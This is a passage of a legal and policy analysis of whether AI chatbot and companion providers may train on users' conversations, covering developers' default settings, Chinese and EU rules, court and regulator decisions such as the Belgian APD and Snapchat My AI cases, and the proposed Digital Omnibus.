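The most detailed comparison of developers' defaults is the Stanford study by King and colleagues, which covers the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links in it, and opened new accounts to record whatever the chatbot showed users. They collected 28 documents, six of them for OpenAI. They then sorted the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and checked each other's work.

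| Developer | Training on chats by default | Keeping chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, judging by a notice in the chatbot | No time limit | The study contradicts itself on whether teenagers could have accounts |
| Anthropic | Yes, from September 2025 | 30 days after an opt-out, otherwise five years | No accounts |
| Google | Yes | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years for chats that people review | Training on chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in |
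| Meta | Yes | No time limit | Accounts from 13, with no stated exception from training |
| Microsoft | Yes | A limited period | Accounts, but no training on chats of signed-in minors |
| OpenAI | Yes | No time limit for some chats | Accounts from 13, with no stated exception from training |

These terms are from May 2025, except for Anthropic's change that September, and companies revise them often. All six companies also appeared to make exceptions to their retention periods by keeping some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

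The companies differed in what else they trained on. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on them. Microsoft was the only one to say it removed details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training, but it also trained on data from its search engine and news site. Meta trained on posts and photos from its social networks. The companies usually excluded business customers from training unless those customers opted in, so they could evidently run their chatbots with opt-in training when customers insisted.

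The study examined what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. If a company said it "may" train on something, King and colleagues generally assumed that it did. They also left out companion apps, including Character.ai, so their results don't show how the makers of products like Mara's treat their users. The study is also inconsistent in places. For example, it lists Google as offering a clear way to opt out in one passage and as lacking one in another. Its finding that training was the default seems solid for five of the companies but less so for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training.

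King and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should require developers to get people's agreement before training on their chats. They argue that most people never change a default, so whoever sets it effectively decides for them.

The main objection to requiring opt-in consent is that developers would lose most of their data. Microsoft argued in its policy that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references, and people who opt in may well differ from other users. But large companies have more conversations than they can use. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if 1% had agreed, OpenAI could still have trained on the chats of seven million people. The objection is stronger for a new companion app with 20,000 users, where 1% would be 200 people.

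### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other five, trained on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if users had opted in or had sent it the material as feedback. In August 2025, it announced that it would ask all consumer users, including paying ones, to choose whether to allow training. They had until 28 September to opt out. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller type, a training switch already set to "on".

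Anthropic said the conversations would help it improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless chats. It justified keeping the data for five years by pointing out that models take years to develop and that older data helps it detect patterns of misuse.

Mireshghallah and Li call the change a reversal of Anthropic's "privacy-first stance". They object that users who had relied on the old promise had to opt out to keep its protection, and that even those who opted out could release a conversation for training by giving it a thumbs-up.

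Anthropic did show every user the choice, which is better than changing a setting that few people would open, and it applied the new terms only to new and resumed conversations. However, it could have shown the same pop-up with the switch off, or with two equal buttons, and it isn't obvious that either would have made the choice harder to understand. The design mainly affected people who clicked without reading. Under EU law, their clicks wouldn't count as consent to training, so Anthropic would need another legal basis for using their chats.

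The reasons for keeping chats for five years are also only partly convincing. Models take a long time to build, but Meta's experiments suggest that recent conversations are more useful for training than old ones. Detecting misuse is a better reason to keep some older chats, but it doesn't explain why a person's choice about training should determine how long Anthropic keeps their chats.

### China's rule for human-like services

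China has a rule specifically about training on conversations with AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless these offer that kind of interaction. They probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

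The regulator had first proposed a stricter rule. Article 15 of its December 2025 draft, as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would have banned training on "user interaction data or users' sensitive personal information" without separate consent. Separate consent means agreement to that use alone, so a company can't get it by having people accept its general terms. Geopolitechs warned that the rule would make such data almost impossible to obtain, because nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on users' data by default and let them opt out.

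The final rule, in the last paragraph of Article 16 of the Measures, is narrower. A provider needs separate consent to train on interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. China's general rules on personal information apply to the rest of the conversation. Article 16 also lets users copy and delete their chat histories.

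If Mara lived in China, her account of her panic attacks would almost certainly be sensitive, since Chinese law puts medical information in that category. But this paragraph of the article doesn't seem to protect the information about Jon's debts, because the article refers to the user's own sensitive information and Jon isn't the user.

The narrower rule may also be harder to follow. Under the draft, a company would have asked before using any conversation. Now it has to find the sensitive parts, which people don't label. For example, "I couldn't get on the train again" looks like a remark about travel unless the reader knows that the user has panic attacks. A cautious company would ask everyone or leave out whole conversations, while others would rely on a filter and train on whatever it missed. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for health data, so European companies may face the same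 problem.

Article 8 may limit how a provider can ask for consent. It prohibits providers from creating emotional dependence by pandering to users, from psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights, and from generating content that draws out private information. An avatar that begged Mara for permission to train on her conversations might breach the article even if she agreed.

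The Measures' own fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. These fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty. Authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would worry most providers more.

When the rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that three major Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. The report doesn't give their reasons. The Measures also require safety assessments, age checks and reminders after every two hours of continuous use, so the suspensions are weak evidence of the consent rule's effect.

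A separate Chinese proposal covers avatars that look human. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, reported that the Cyberspace Administration was taking comments on the draft until 6 May 2026. According to Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, the draft would forbid modelling a particular person's face or voice without that person's consent. Chen was still urging the government to adopt it in August. The draft would matter to Mara if her provider wanted to build a new avatar that spoke in her voice.

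### Children's consent

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by their country, which can't be below 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that they have. The rule applies only when the company relies on consent. A company that claims legitimate interest doesn't need a parent's permission under Article 8, but it must give particular weight to children's interests.

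In the United States, the federal law on children's online privacy covers only those under 13, which leaves a gap for teenagers. The companies in the Stanford study differed most in how they treated this group. Google asks 13- to 18-year-olds to opt in, which gives them more protection than adults get but assumes that they can understand the question. Microsoft avoids that problem by excluding signed-in minors from training.

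Either approach works only if the company knows how old its users are. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic accepted only adults but didn't verify people's ages before they opened an account. If a 15-year-old claims to be 18 and leaves the training switch on, the company will train on the conversations as if an adult had written them.

China's Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. Providers need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14 or to use those children's personal information. Chinese law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so Article 16 should cover even a young child's chat about football.

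Parental consent is complicated when a child's conversations are private. Geopolitechs describes a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and whose parent asks the company to delete the whole history. The December draft would have given parents that right, but the final Measures dropped it. Parents can still block particular characters and see an overview of how their child uses the service.

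Training raises the opposite problem, because a parent may agree to it when the child would have refused. A 12-year-old may have told the companion about fights at home, and the parent deciding whether the company can use those conversations may have been involved in those fights. Requiring agreement from both parent and child would help, but a child who has grown attached to the avatar may find it even harder to refuse than Mara would. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors cited by Xinhua, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. For companions that children use, leaving their conversations out of training is simpler and safer than relying on any form of consent.

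## Legitimate interest: training without asking first

A provider that doesn't want to ask Mara for consent, or that has only a careless click from her, will probably claim legitimate interest, as Luka and Chai do. Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a company can rely on this basis only if it is pursuing a legitimate interest, it needs the data for that interest, and the person's interests and rights don't override it.

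The EDPB says companies should not treat legitimate interest as a "last resort" when no other legal basis fits. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, quotes this from the second version of the EDPB's guidelines on the subject, adopted on 10 November 2026. Wery, a lawyer, thinks many companies ask for consent almost by reflex, even though it is hard to obtain and people can withdraw it.

The company must assess whether it meets the conditions before it starts training, and should keep a record of its reasoning. Belgium's inspectors often found this record inadequate in AI projects, according to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*.

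Meeting all three conditions is not enough to allow training on Mara's account of her panic attacks. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one.

### What the provider stands to gain

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a company's interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users. CNIL also accepts improving a product's performance.

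The EU's Court of Justice held in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024) that a commercial interest can also be legitimate, as long as it isn't against the law. In that case, the Dutch tennis association had passed its members' details to sponsors for a fee. According to Wery, the 2026 guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the first version did, but don't give every interest the same weight.

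The guidelines also distinguish an interest, which is the benefit a company seeks, from a purpose, which is what it uses the data for. Mara's provider has an interest in selling a companion that people like. Its purpose is to train the next version to give better replies.

The main objection is that a "better" avatar may only be one that people talk to for longer. Meta trained its characters to increase engagement, and a companion's maker has the same incentive. If Mara talks to the avatar for an extra hour each night, it may be helping her or keeping her awake.

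This objection probably doesn't defeat the provider's claim at this stage, because the first condition rules out little beyond unlawful aims. For example, a company could not claim a legitimate interest in building an avatar that manipulates people in ways the EU's AI Act bans. An interest in longer conversations would probably qualify, but it should count for little against Mara's interests. The provider would have a stronger case if it measured improvement differently, such as by how often users complain about a reply.

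### Whether the provider needs Mara's recordings

To meet the second condition, the provider must show that training on the data would serve its interest and that it couldn't achieve much the same result in a less intrusive way. Opinion 28/2024 applies this test to the amount of data as well. If a developer could build the same model without personal data, using personal data isn't necessary.

Some of the data the provider holds clearly fails this test. The provider doesn't need the sound of Mara's voice to train a model that writes text. It could learn that she dislikes lists from her complaint and the few messages before it, without using six months of conversation.

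It is harder to say whether providers need real users' conversations at all. The experiments described earlier suggest that these conversations help, though providers could manage with far fewer of them.

The strongest objection is that the provider could ask first. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted sponsors to have their details. That would have given members control over their data and limited the disclosure to what was necessary. Mara talks to her provider's agent every evening, so the provider could ask her at least as easily.

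However, if this argument were taken to its limit, companies could almost never rely on legitimate interest with their own customers, because they can nearly always ask them for consent. The GDPR lists consent and legitimate interest as alternatives and doesn't rank them. Relying on consent might also make the next model worse at talking to people with anxiety, if few of them agreed to let their conversations be used for training.

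The objection is therefore stronger against a large provider than against a new companion app with few users. A large provider should have to explain why conversations from the users who agree aren't enough. Improving a companion is also closer to what Mara signed up for than selling members' details to sponsors is to what the members signed up for.

### Whether Mara's interests override the provider's

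The third condition requires the provider to weigh its interest against Mara's. Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to consider the type of data, the context, the possible consequences, and what people can reasonably expect. Little is at stake when Mara asks for a pasta recipe. More is at stake with Jon's debts, because he could suffer if the wrong person learned of them and he gains nothing from a better avatar.

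In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override the interests of Facebook's users, given how much data Meta collected and how this affected them. Meta was combining people's Facebook data with their activity on other websites and apps. A company that uses only chats with its own AI companion collects data from fewer sources, although that data may be more intimate.

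A company can't create a reasonable expectation just by mentioning training in its privacy policy. CNIL and the EDPB both consider the user's relationship with the company and the privacy settings. The EDPB also considers whether the data were public, what kind of service the company offers, and how others might later use the model. Mara knows she is talking to software that the company keeps updating, which helps the provider, but she was confiding in the avatar, which counts against the provider here as it does in the compatibility test.

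One objection to relying on users' expectations is that companies can shape them. If nearly every chatbot trains on conversations by default, people will come to expect it, and that expectation will help to justify the practice. Authorities can partly avoid this by asking what a reasonable person would expect from the service and the promises made for it, instead of what users have become resigned to. A company that advertises a discreet companion would then find it harder than one that sells a general assistant to claim that users expected training.

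The provider can also improve its position by reducing the risk to Mara. The mitigating measures in Opinion 28/2024 include:

- masking personal details or replacing them with invented ones
- leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them
- letting people opt out before training starts, without having to give a reason
- taking steps to stop the model from repeating personal data

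CNIL recommends similar measures, including an opt-out that goes further than the GDPR's right to object. A two-week delay would give Mara time to change her mind. A provider that retrained its model as quickly as Cursor does could not offer that delay.

The EDPB's two documents seem to differ on which measures count. Under Opinion 28/2024, a company shouldn't present something the GDPR already requires, such as keeping data secure, as a mitigating measure. Wery reports that under the 2026 guidelines, the balancing includes safeguards the GDPR already requires, as well as the benefits of the processing. The two positions may be compatible. Secure storage reduces Mara's risk by making a leak less likely, but a company whose use of data would still be too intrusive must do more than comply with its existing duties.

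The provider would have a reasonable case for training on short text excerpts of Mara's everyday conversation if it delayed the training, made opting out easy and removed names. Its case for using the passages about Jon is much weaker, because he doesn't know about the training and so can't opt out.

Careful people could still weigh these interests differently. Wery considers it an open question how far an authority may replace a company's assessment with its own when the law leaves room for judgement. If authorities only check that a company's reasoning was defensible, most well-documented training on users' ordinary chats will probably pass.

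### The Belgian decision of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données (APD) announced a decision on almost exactly this question. The case concerned an app, which the APD did not name, that lets people create personalised chatbots. The complainants said the company had no valid legal basis for using people's personal data to train and run the chatbots.

The APD reached different results for the ordinary and sensitive data in the conversations. For ordinary data, it accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training. It found that the company had a legitimate reason to optimise its model, and needed to do so, because this made the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant. It also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect this use of their data, and that the company had several safeguards to protect their rights.

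For sensitive data, the APD held that the company needed users' explicit consent, which it did not have. The authority's definition of such data covers information about a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs, and information from which someone could infer these things. The remark about not getting on the train might therefore count as sensitive.

The company had also told users too little about how it used both kinds of data to run and train the chatbots. During the proceedings, it updated its privacy policy for the ordinary data.

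The APD held that users could expect the company to train on their ordinary conversations, even though it also found that the company had not explained this properly. These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile. They are compatible if users' expectations come mainly from the kind of service, but that is a generous view of what users know.

The APD reprimanded the company and ordered it to bring its training on sensitive conversations into line with the GDPR and to properly inform users about that training. The company has four months to comply, after which it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two orders it hasn't met. The authority chose this approach partly because of the changes the company had already made.

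A company that missed the deadline by a month would owe about €60,000. That could hurt a small developer, but a large one might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to rebuild its training process. The announcement mentions no fine for past training and no order to delete the existing model.

The parties have 30 days to appeal, until mid-December 2026 if the period started on the day of the announcement. An appeal could well succeed. According to act legal, the Market Court, which hears appeals against the APD's decisions, ruled in 25 cases in 2025 and annulled 13 of the decisions in whole or in part. These figures cover every kind of case, and companies presumably appeal only when they think they have a chance.

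If the decision stands, Mara's provider could train on her everyday conversation without asking her, but not on what she said about her health. The provider would have the same trouble finding the sensitive parts as companies under China's rule, so it may have to ask most of its users anyway. In that case, it would gain little from not needing consent for everyday conversation.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

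A German court had taken a more permissive view in 2025. Meta planned to train its AI on what adult users in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 27 May that year. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and no equally effective but less intrusive way to do so. In balancing this interest against those of users, it gave weight to the posts being public and already findable through search engines. Meta had also announced its plans, and users could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or making them private. The court noted that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead authority, shared its view and had not moved to stop the training.

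The ruling offers limited support to a companion's maker because Mara never published anything. Her conversations are closer to the private messages that Meta said it would leave out. The decision was also provisional, made in urgent proceedings, and a court could revise it after a full hearing.

The court was more lenient than the Belgian authority on sensitive data. It accepted that the posts would include such data, but held that users who publish sensitive facts about themselves have made them public, an exception under Article 9. For facts about other people, it held that the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove them. Neither argument helps Mara's provider use what she said about her panic attacks, because she was talking about herself and told only the avatar. The second might let the provider use facts about Jon's health until he asks for their removal,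 which he can't do unless he finds out that the provider has them.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's case against OpenAI concerned whether the company had chosen a legal basis before training ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the service there, partly because it saw no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using it for training. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) report in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* that in April the Garante told OpenAI to remove references to performance of a contract as a legal basis and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. The Garante therefore did not rule out training without consent.

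Italy's data protection authority lifted the ban soon afterwards, when OpenAI promised more privacy controls. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the decision to impose the ban poorly reasoned and said it missed the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR. Dewitte, in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, thought the remedy was superficial because letting users object could not provide a legal basis for the data OpenAI had already used to train earlier models.

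Dewitte is right about timing. An opt-out can help a company pass the balancing test for future training, but it gives people no choice about training that has already happened. OpenAI might still have had a legitimate interest in the earlier training, but it would have had to show this without relying on the new controls.

In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been transparent enough with users. The fine also covered the lack of age checks and a data breach that OpenAI had failed to report to the authority. The Garante also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

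OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case is therefore weak authority for punishing a company that chooses its legal basis late. It also gives little guidance on how to weigh a user's interests against a developer's, because the Garante's main complaint about training was that OpenAI had not chosen a legal basis in time.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

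The EU may soon write a rule on this into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act is already in force, but the part on data protection isn't. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the governments and Parliament then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission.

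The Council's version includes a new Article 88bis on AI and a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes how they would work:

| Question | GDPR in December 2026 | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary data | A company can claim legitimate interest if it meets the three conditions | The same, but the GDPR would expressly name developing and running AI as uses that can rely on it |
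| Sensitive data left in a training set | The company needs an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent | A new exception for incidental remnants; the company must delete any it finds or, if it can't, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties |
| Right to object | Applies if the company relies on legitimate interest or a public task | Applies to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis |
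| Coded data passed to another company | May not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify anyone, under the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* | A similar rule in the GDPR itself, which would not exempt processors |

For ordinary conversations, the new article would change less than one might expect from the debate about it. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and the Belgian authority has accepted it for a chatbot app. The article would mainly make relying on it harder to challenge.

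The exception for sensitive data could matter much more. A company needs explicit consent to train on such data under the Belgian decision, but it might not under the Council's text if the data remained only incidentally in what it collected and it deleted any it found.

It isn't clear that this would help Mara's provider. A shop's chatbot collects health data incidentally when a customer happens to mention an illness, but a companion offered for emotional support invites people to talk about their health, and its provider knowingly keeps those conversations. The provider could argue that it wants them only for their style, but that would be a very broad reading of "incidental". If courts accepted the argument, the exception would cover the services that collect the most sensitive data.

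The duty to keep such data out of the model's outputs would also protect Mara less than deletion would. The provider could leave her account of a panic attack in the training set as long as it stopped the model from repeating it, and people at the company might still be able to read it.

Supporters argue that the package would cut costs and make European companies more competitive. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. Ireland, which chairs the Council, presents the changes as a simplification that keeps existing policy goals (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Businesses have generally welcomed the Commission's plans, while trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil-society groups oppose them (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

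The harshest criticism comes from noyb, a privacy organisation chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. In *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), Schrems argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's right to privacy. noyb says companies could use chats and posts from decades ago, including data about people who were never their customers. It expects the largest US companies to benefit most because they hold the most data. It also considers the safeguards in Article 88bis meaningless because they refer to duties that companies already have.

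noyb also says that using personal data for AI would become lawful automatically. Cornelißen disagrees, pointing out that Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f) and so keeps the balancing test. If that is right, noyb overstates the change, because an authority could still find that Mara's interests override the provider's. But a company would be able to point to a law that names AI training as a suitable use of legitimate interest, and an authority might hesitate to rule against it.

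They also interpret the right to object differently. Cornelißen thinks the Council extends it to every legal basis, while noyb thinks the Council only restates the existing right. The difference would matter to Mara if her provider claimed that training was part of its contract with her, because she currently has no right to object to processing on that basis.

One of the Commission's most disputed proposals would change the definition of personal data so that information might fall outside the GDPR for one company even if another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in a joint opinion, and EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The Council has kept the existing definition, although its new article on pseudonymised data restores part of the proposal.

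A temporary committee of the Dutch parliament has raised a procedural objection in a document published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service. The committee says lawmakers must carefully justify why new rules on personal data are necessary and proportionate. According to noyb, the Commission made its proposal without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

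Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says Germany supported the AI provision. Both could be true, since Germany's reported complaints concern cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. A vote against the Council's position therefore doesn't show that a government wants stricter limits on training.

Parliament may be harder to persuade than the Council. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). By then, NGOs had called the AI provision a "blanket permission". Even if Parliament accepts the provision, the negotiators could still change what counts as incidental or require companies to offer an opt-out before training starts.

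## Sensitive facts and people who never agreed

Legitimate interest can at most justify training on the ordinary parts of Mara's recordings. To use what she said about her panic attacks, the provider also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Jon's case is a separate problem because he has never opened the app and the provider has no practical way to ask for his consent.

Article 9 prohibits controllers from processing special category data. This category covers data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Most of the ten exceptions, such as those for medical treatment, legal claims and a church's records of its members, have nothing to do with a companion app.

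The exception for scientific research needs a basis in EU or national law, and work on a commercial product will rarely qualify. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" helped Meta in its Cologne court case, but it doesn't help the maker of an AI companion. According to IEU Monitoring, the EU's Court of Justice has held that typing something into an app doesn't make it public unless the person has explicitly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. That leaves explicit consent as the exception the maker can rely on.

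### Sensitive facts in ordinary words

Whether Article 9 covers a remark such as "I couldn't get on the train again" depends on how much a reader may deduce from it.

In *Case C-184/20*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The declarations, which an authority published online, included the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't on Article 9's list, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as the law firm MHC quotes the judgment. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply, against the advice of its Advocate General.

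In 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to an online pharmacy, holding that customers' orders for medicines were health data even though some customers might be buying for somebody else. Information can therefore count as health data even when what it implies about a person's health is only probable.

If any possible inference counted, almost every long conversation would be sensitive. A man who mentions his husband reveals his sexual orientation, and a woman who wants dinner ready at sunset during Ramadan probably reveals her religion. Language models can also draw inferences that no human reader would, so the category would grow as models improve. In the Lithuanian case, though, the sensitive fact was easy to infer from the name. A workable limit would be to count only inferences that an ordinary reader of the passage would draw, but the Court hasn't adopted such a limit.

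### One sensitive fact in a mixed record

Suppose Mara talks for forty minutes about a film, her job and what to cook, and says one sentence about a panic attack. The Court of Justice of the European Union set the rule for such mixtures in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (*Case C-252/21*). Meta had tracked people on websites and apps, some of which concerned health, dating or politics. The Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

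When someone talks to an avatar, the "set" could be a single sentence, the evening's conversation, Mara's six months of recordings, or everything the provider has collected from everyone. A microphone records continuously, so the provider can't keep the panic attack out during collection. But by the time it trains a model, the provider has a transcript and can leave out a sentence or a whole evening.

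The conversation seems the most sensible unit for training. Single sentences are too small, because whether one reveals a health fact often depends on what came before, and a provider can drop one conversation and keep the others. But the Court referred to the time of collection, so a strict authority could hold that separating the data after collection is too late.

### Snapchat's chatbot and advertising

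In *33 O 120/24* (2026), decided on 17 September, Cologne's regional court (Landgericht Köln) applied both of the Court's Meta rulings, on mixed data and on a company's intentions, to a chatbot. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, had sued Snap Group Limited, which provides Snapchat to users in Germany. Snapchat is open to people aged 13 and over and includes My AI, a chatbot built on ChatGPT.

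People had to confirm a pop-up before first using My AI. In it, Snap explained that My AI's content stays stored unless the user deletes it, and that My AI could use what people told it to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, "including ads". Snap told the court that it used people's messages to decide whether to show an ad in My AI and which one.

Snap argued that it processed only non-sensitive data and that its advertisements responded to the context of a chat, not to a profile of the person. It also argued that users who typed in sensitive facts against its advice were forcing those facts on the company, and that Article 9 shouldn't apply to data a company never wanted. de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) explains that this matters well beyond chatbots, because job applicants mention disabilities nobody asked about and customers describe illnesses in contact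 forms.

The court rejected the argument. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice had held that the prohibition applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. My AI also invited such information by greeting new users with "You can ask me all kinds of questions…". Snap advised users not to share sensitive facts on a subpage of its privacy site. The court, as quoted in Föhlisch's *LG Köln*, considered this only a non-binding recommendation that most users wouldn't see. The judges added that teenagers are less aware of the risks than adults.

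Once Article 9 applied, Snap could not rely on legitimate interest. It hadn't claimed to have explicit consent, and no other exception applied. The court found that Snap would have lost even if Article 9 hadn't applied, because pressing "Okay" on the pop-up wasn't consent and Snap couldn't rely on a legitimate interest that it hadn't told users about when it collected their data. According to *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court didn't decide how to balance the two sides' interests, but doubted that the balance would have favoured Snap, given its young users.

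Snap must stop using My AI data for advertising in the way the pop-up described, or risk a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court also banned Snap from pre-ticking boxes for advertising and from preselecting alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. The judgment was not yet final in mid-October (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*), but vzbv can enforce these bans before it is final if it deposits €20,000 as security (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*).

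The order doesn't stop Snap from training a model on the chats. The pop-up mentioned improving Snap's products in the same sentence as advertising, but vzbv asked the court to ban only the advertising.

Most of the court's reasoning would also apply to training, because its account of Article 9 does not depend on what the company does with the data afterwards. Mara's provider invites confidences far more openly than My AI did, so it could hardly argue that she forced information about her panic attacks on it. Pfitzer expects the judgment to matter even for customer-service bots and appointment assistants.

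A provider can more easily address the finding on legitimate interest, because a notice that states the interest would remove that defect. An advertisement chosen from Mara's words is shown to her, perhaps while she is still upset, whereas training on those words slightly influences the answers that all users get. This difference between advertising and training could also help the provider when an authority balances interests, but Article 9 involves no such balancing.

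Löffel Abrar's *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots* argues that the Court of Justice's decision on when data are sensitive doesn't settle when a company has collected them. The data-protection authority of the German state of Saarland once took the position that a company hasn't collected data that somebody forced on it if it doesn't intend to process them. The company would become responsible for such data only when it deliberately used them further.

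This distinction would help a shop that receives an unwanted medical history and deletes it. It seems to help much less with training, which deliberately reuses the stored chats. A provider could reply that it deliberately uses the collection without wanting any particular fact in it, and a higher court might accept that. An appeal by Snap would go to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which in 2025 was more lenient towards Meta's training on public posts.

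### What a filter leaves behind

A provider that wants to train without explicit consent will try to remove the sensitive conversations first. Suppose it has 10 million conversations and 500,000 of them (5%) contain a health fact. A filter that catches 95% of those will miss 25,000. These numbers are invented, and 5% may be low for an AI companion that people use when they are anxious.

The 25,000 missed conversations would make up only about one in 380 of those left for training. The chance of at least one miss is much higher for a regular user, because the filter has to catch every sensitive conversation. If Mara mentioned her panic attacks in 40 conversations, a filter that catches 95% would miss two of them on average.

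| Share of health conversations caught | Missed out of 500,000 | Chance of catching all 40 of Mara's |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25,000 | 13% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 96% |

The last column assumes that each miss is independent. But Mara probably has her own way of describing an attack, so a filter could miss nearly all 40 conversations or catch every one, depending on whether it recognises her wording.

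Filters also remove harmless material. If this one wrongly flagged 2% of the 9.5 million other conversations, the provider would lose 190,000 of them. A more cautious filter would usually remove more, and might remove most conversations in which anyone sounds unhappy. The next companion would then learn little about comforting people.

On a strict reading of the *Meta* judgment, even one sensitive conversation missed by the filter could make it unlawful to train on the whole set. With 500,000 health conversations, the filter would have to catch more than 99.9998% for the provider to expect fewer than one miss, and no one could realistically promise that for free-form conversation. Improving the filter from 95% to 99.9% would keep 24,500 more health conversations from reaching the model, but on this reading the provider would gain nothing legally.

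Under the strict reading, the provider would also need an Article 9 exception to run the filter that keeps health facts out of training, because the filter has to process those facts to find them. If this requirement discouraged companies from looking for sensitive data, it would not protect the people the data describes.

But the remainder shouldn't be dismissed as harmless. The provider knows in advance that roughly 25,000 conversations will get through, even if it doesn't know which ones, and the people in them never agreed. If a tolerable error rate were enough, a company could double its collection and the number of people affected and still comply.

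The fairest answer probably depends, as it would under the Digital Omnibus, on whether the service collects health facts only incidentally. If a shop filters its chatbot's conversations carefully, has someone test the filter on a sample, and deletes any health facts it finds later, an authority could reasonably tolerate the few that remain. The provider of a companion chatbot has a much weaker claim to that tolerance.

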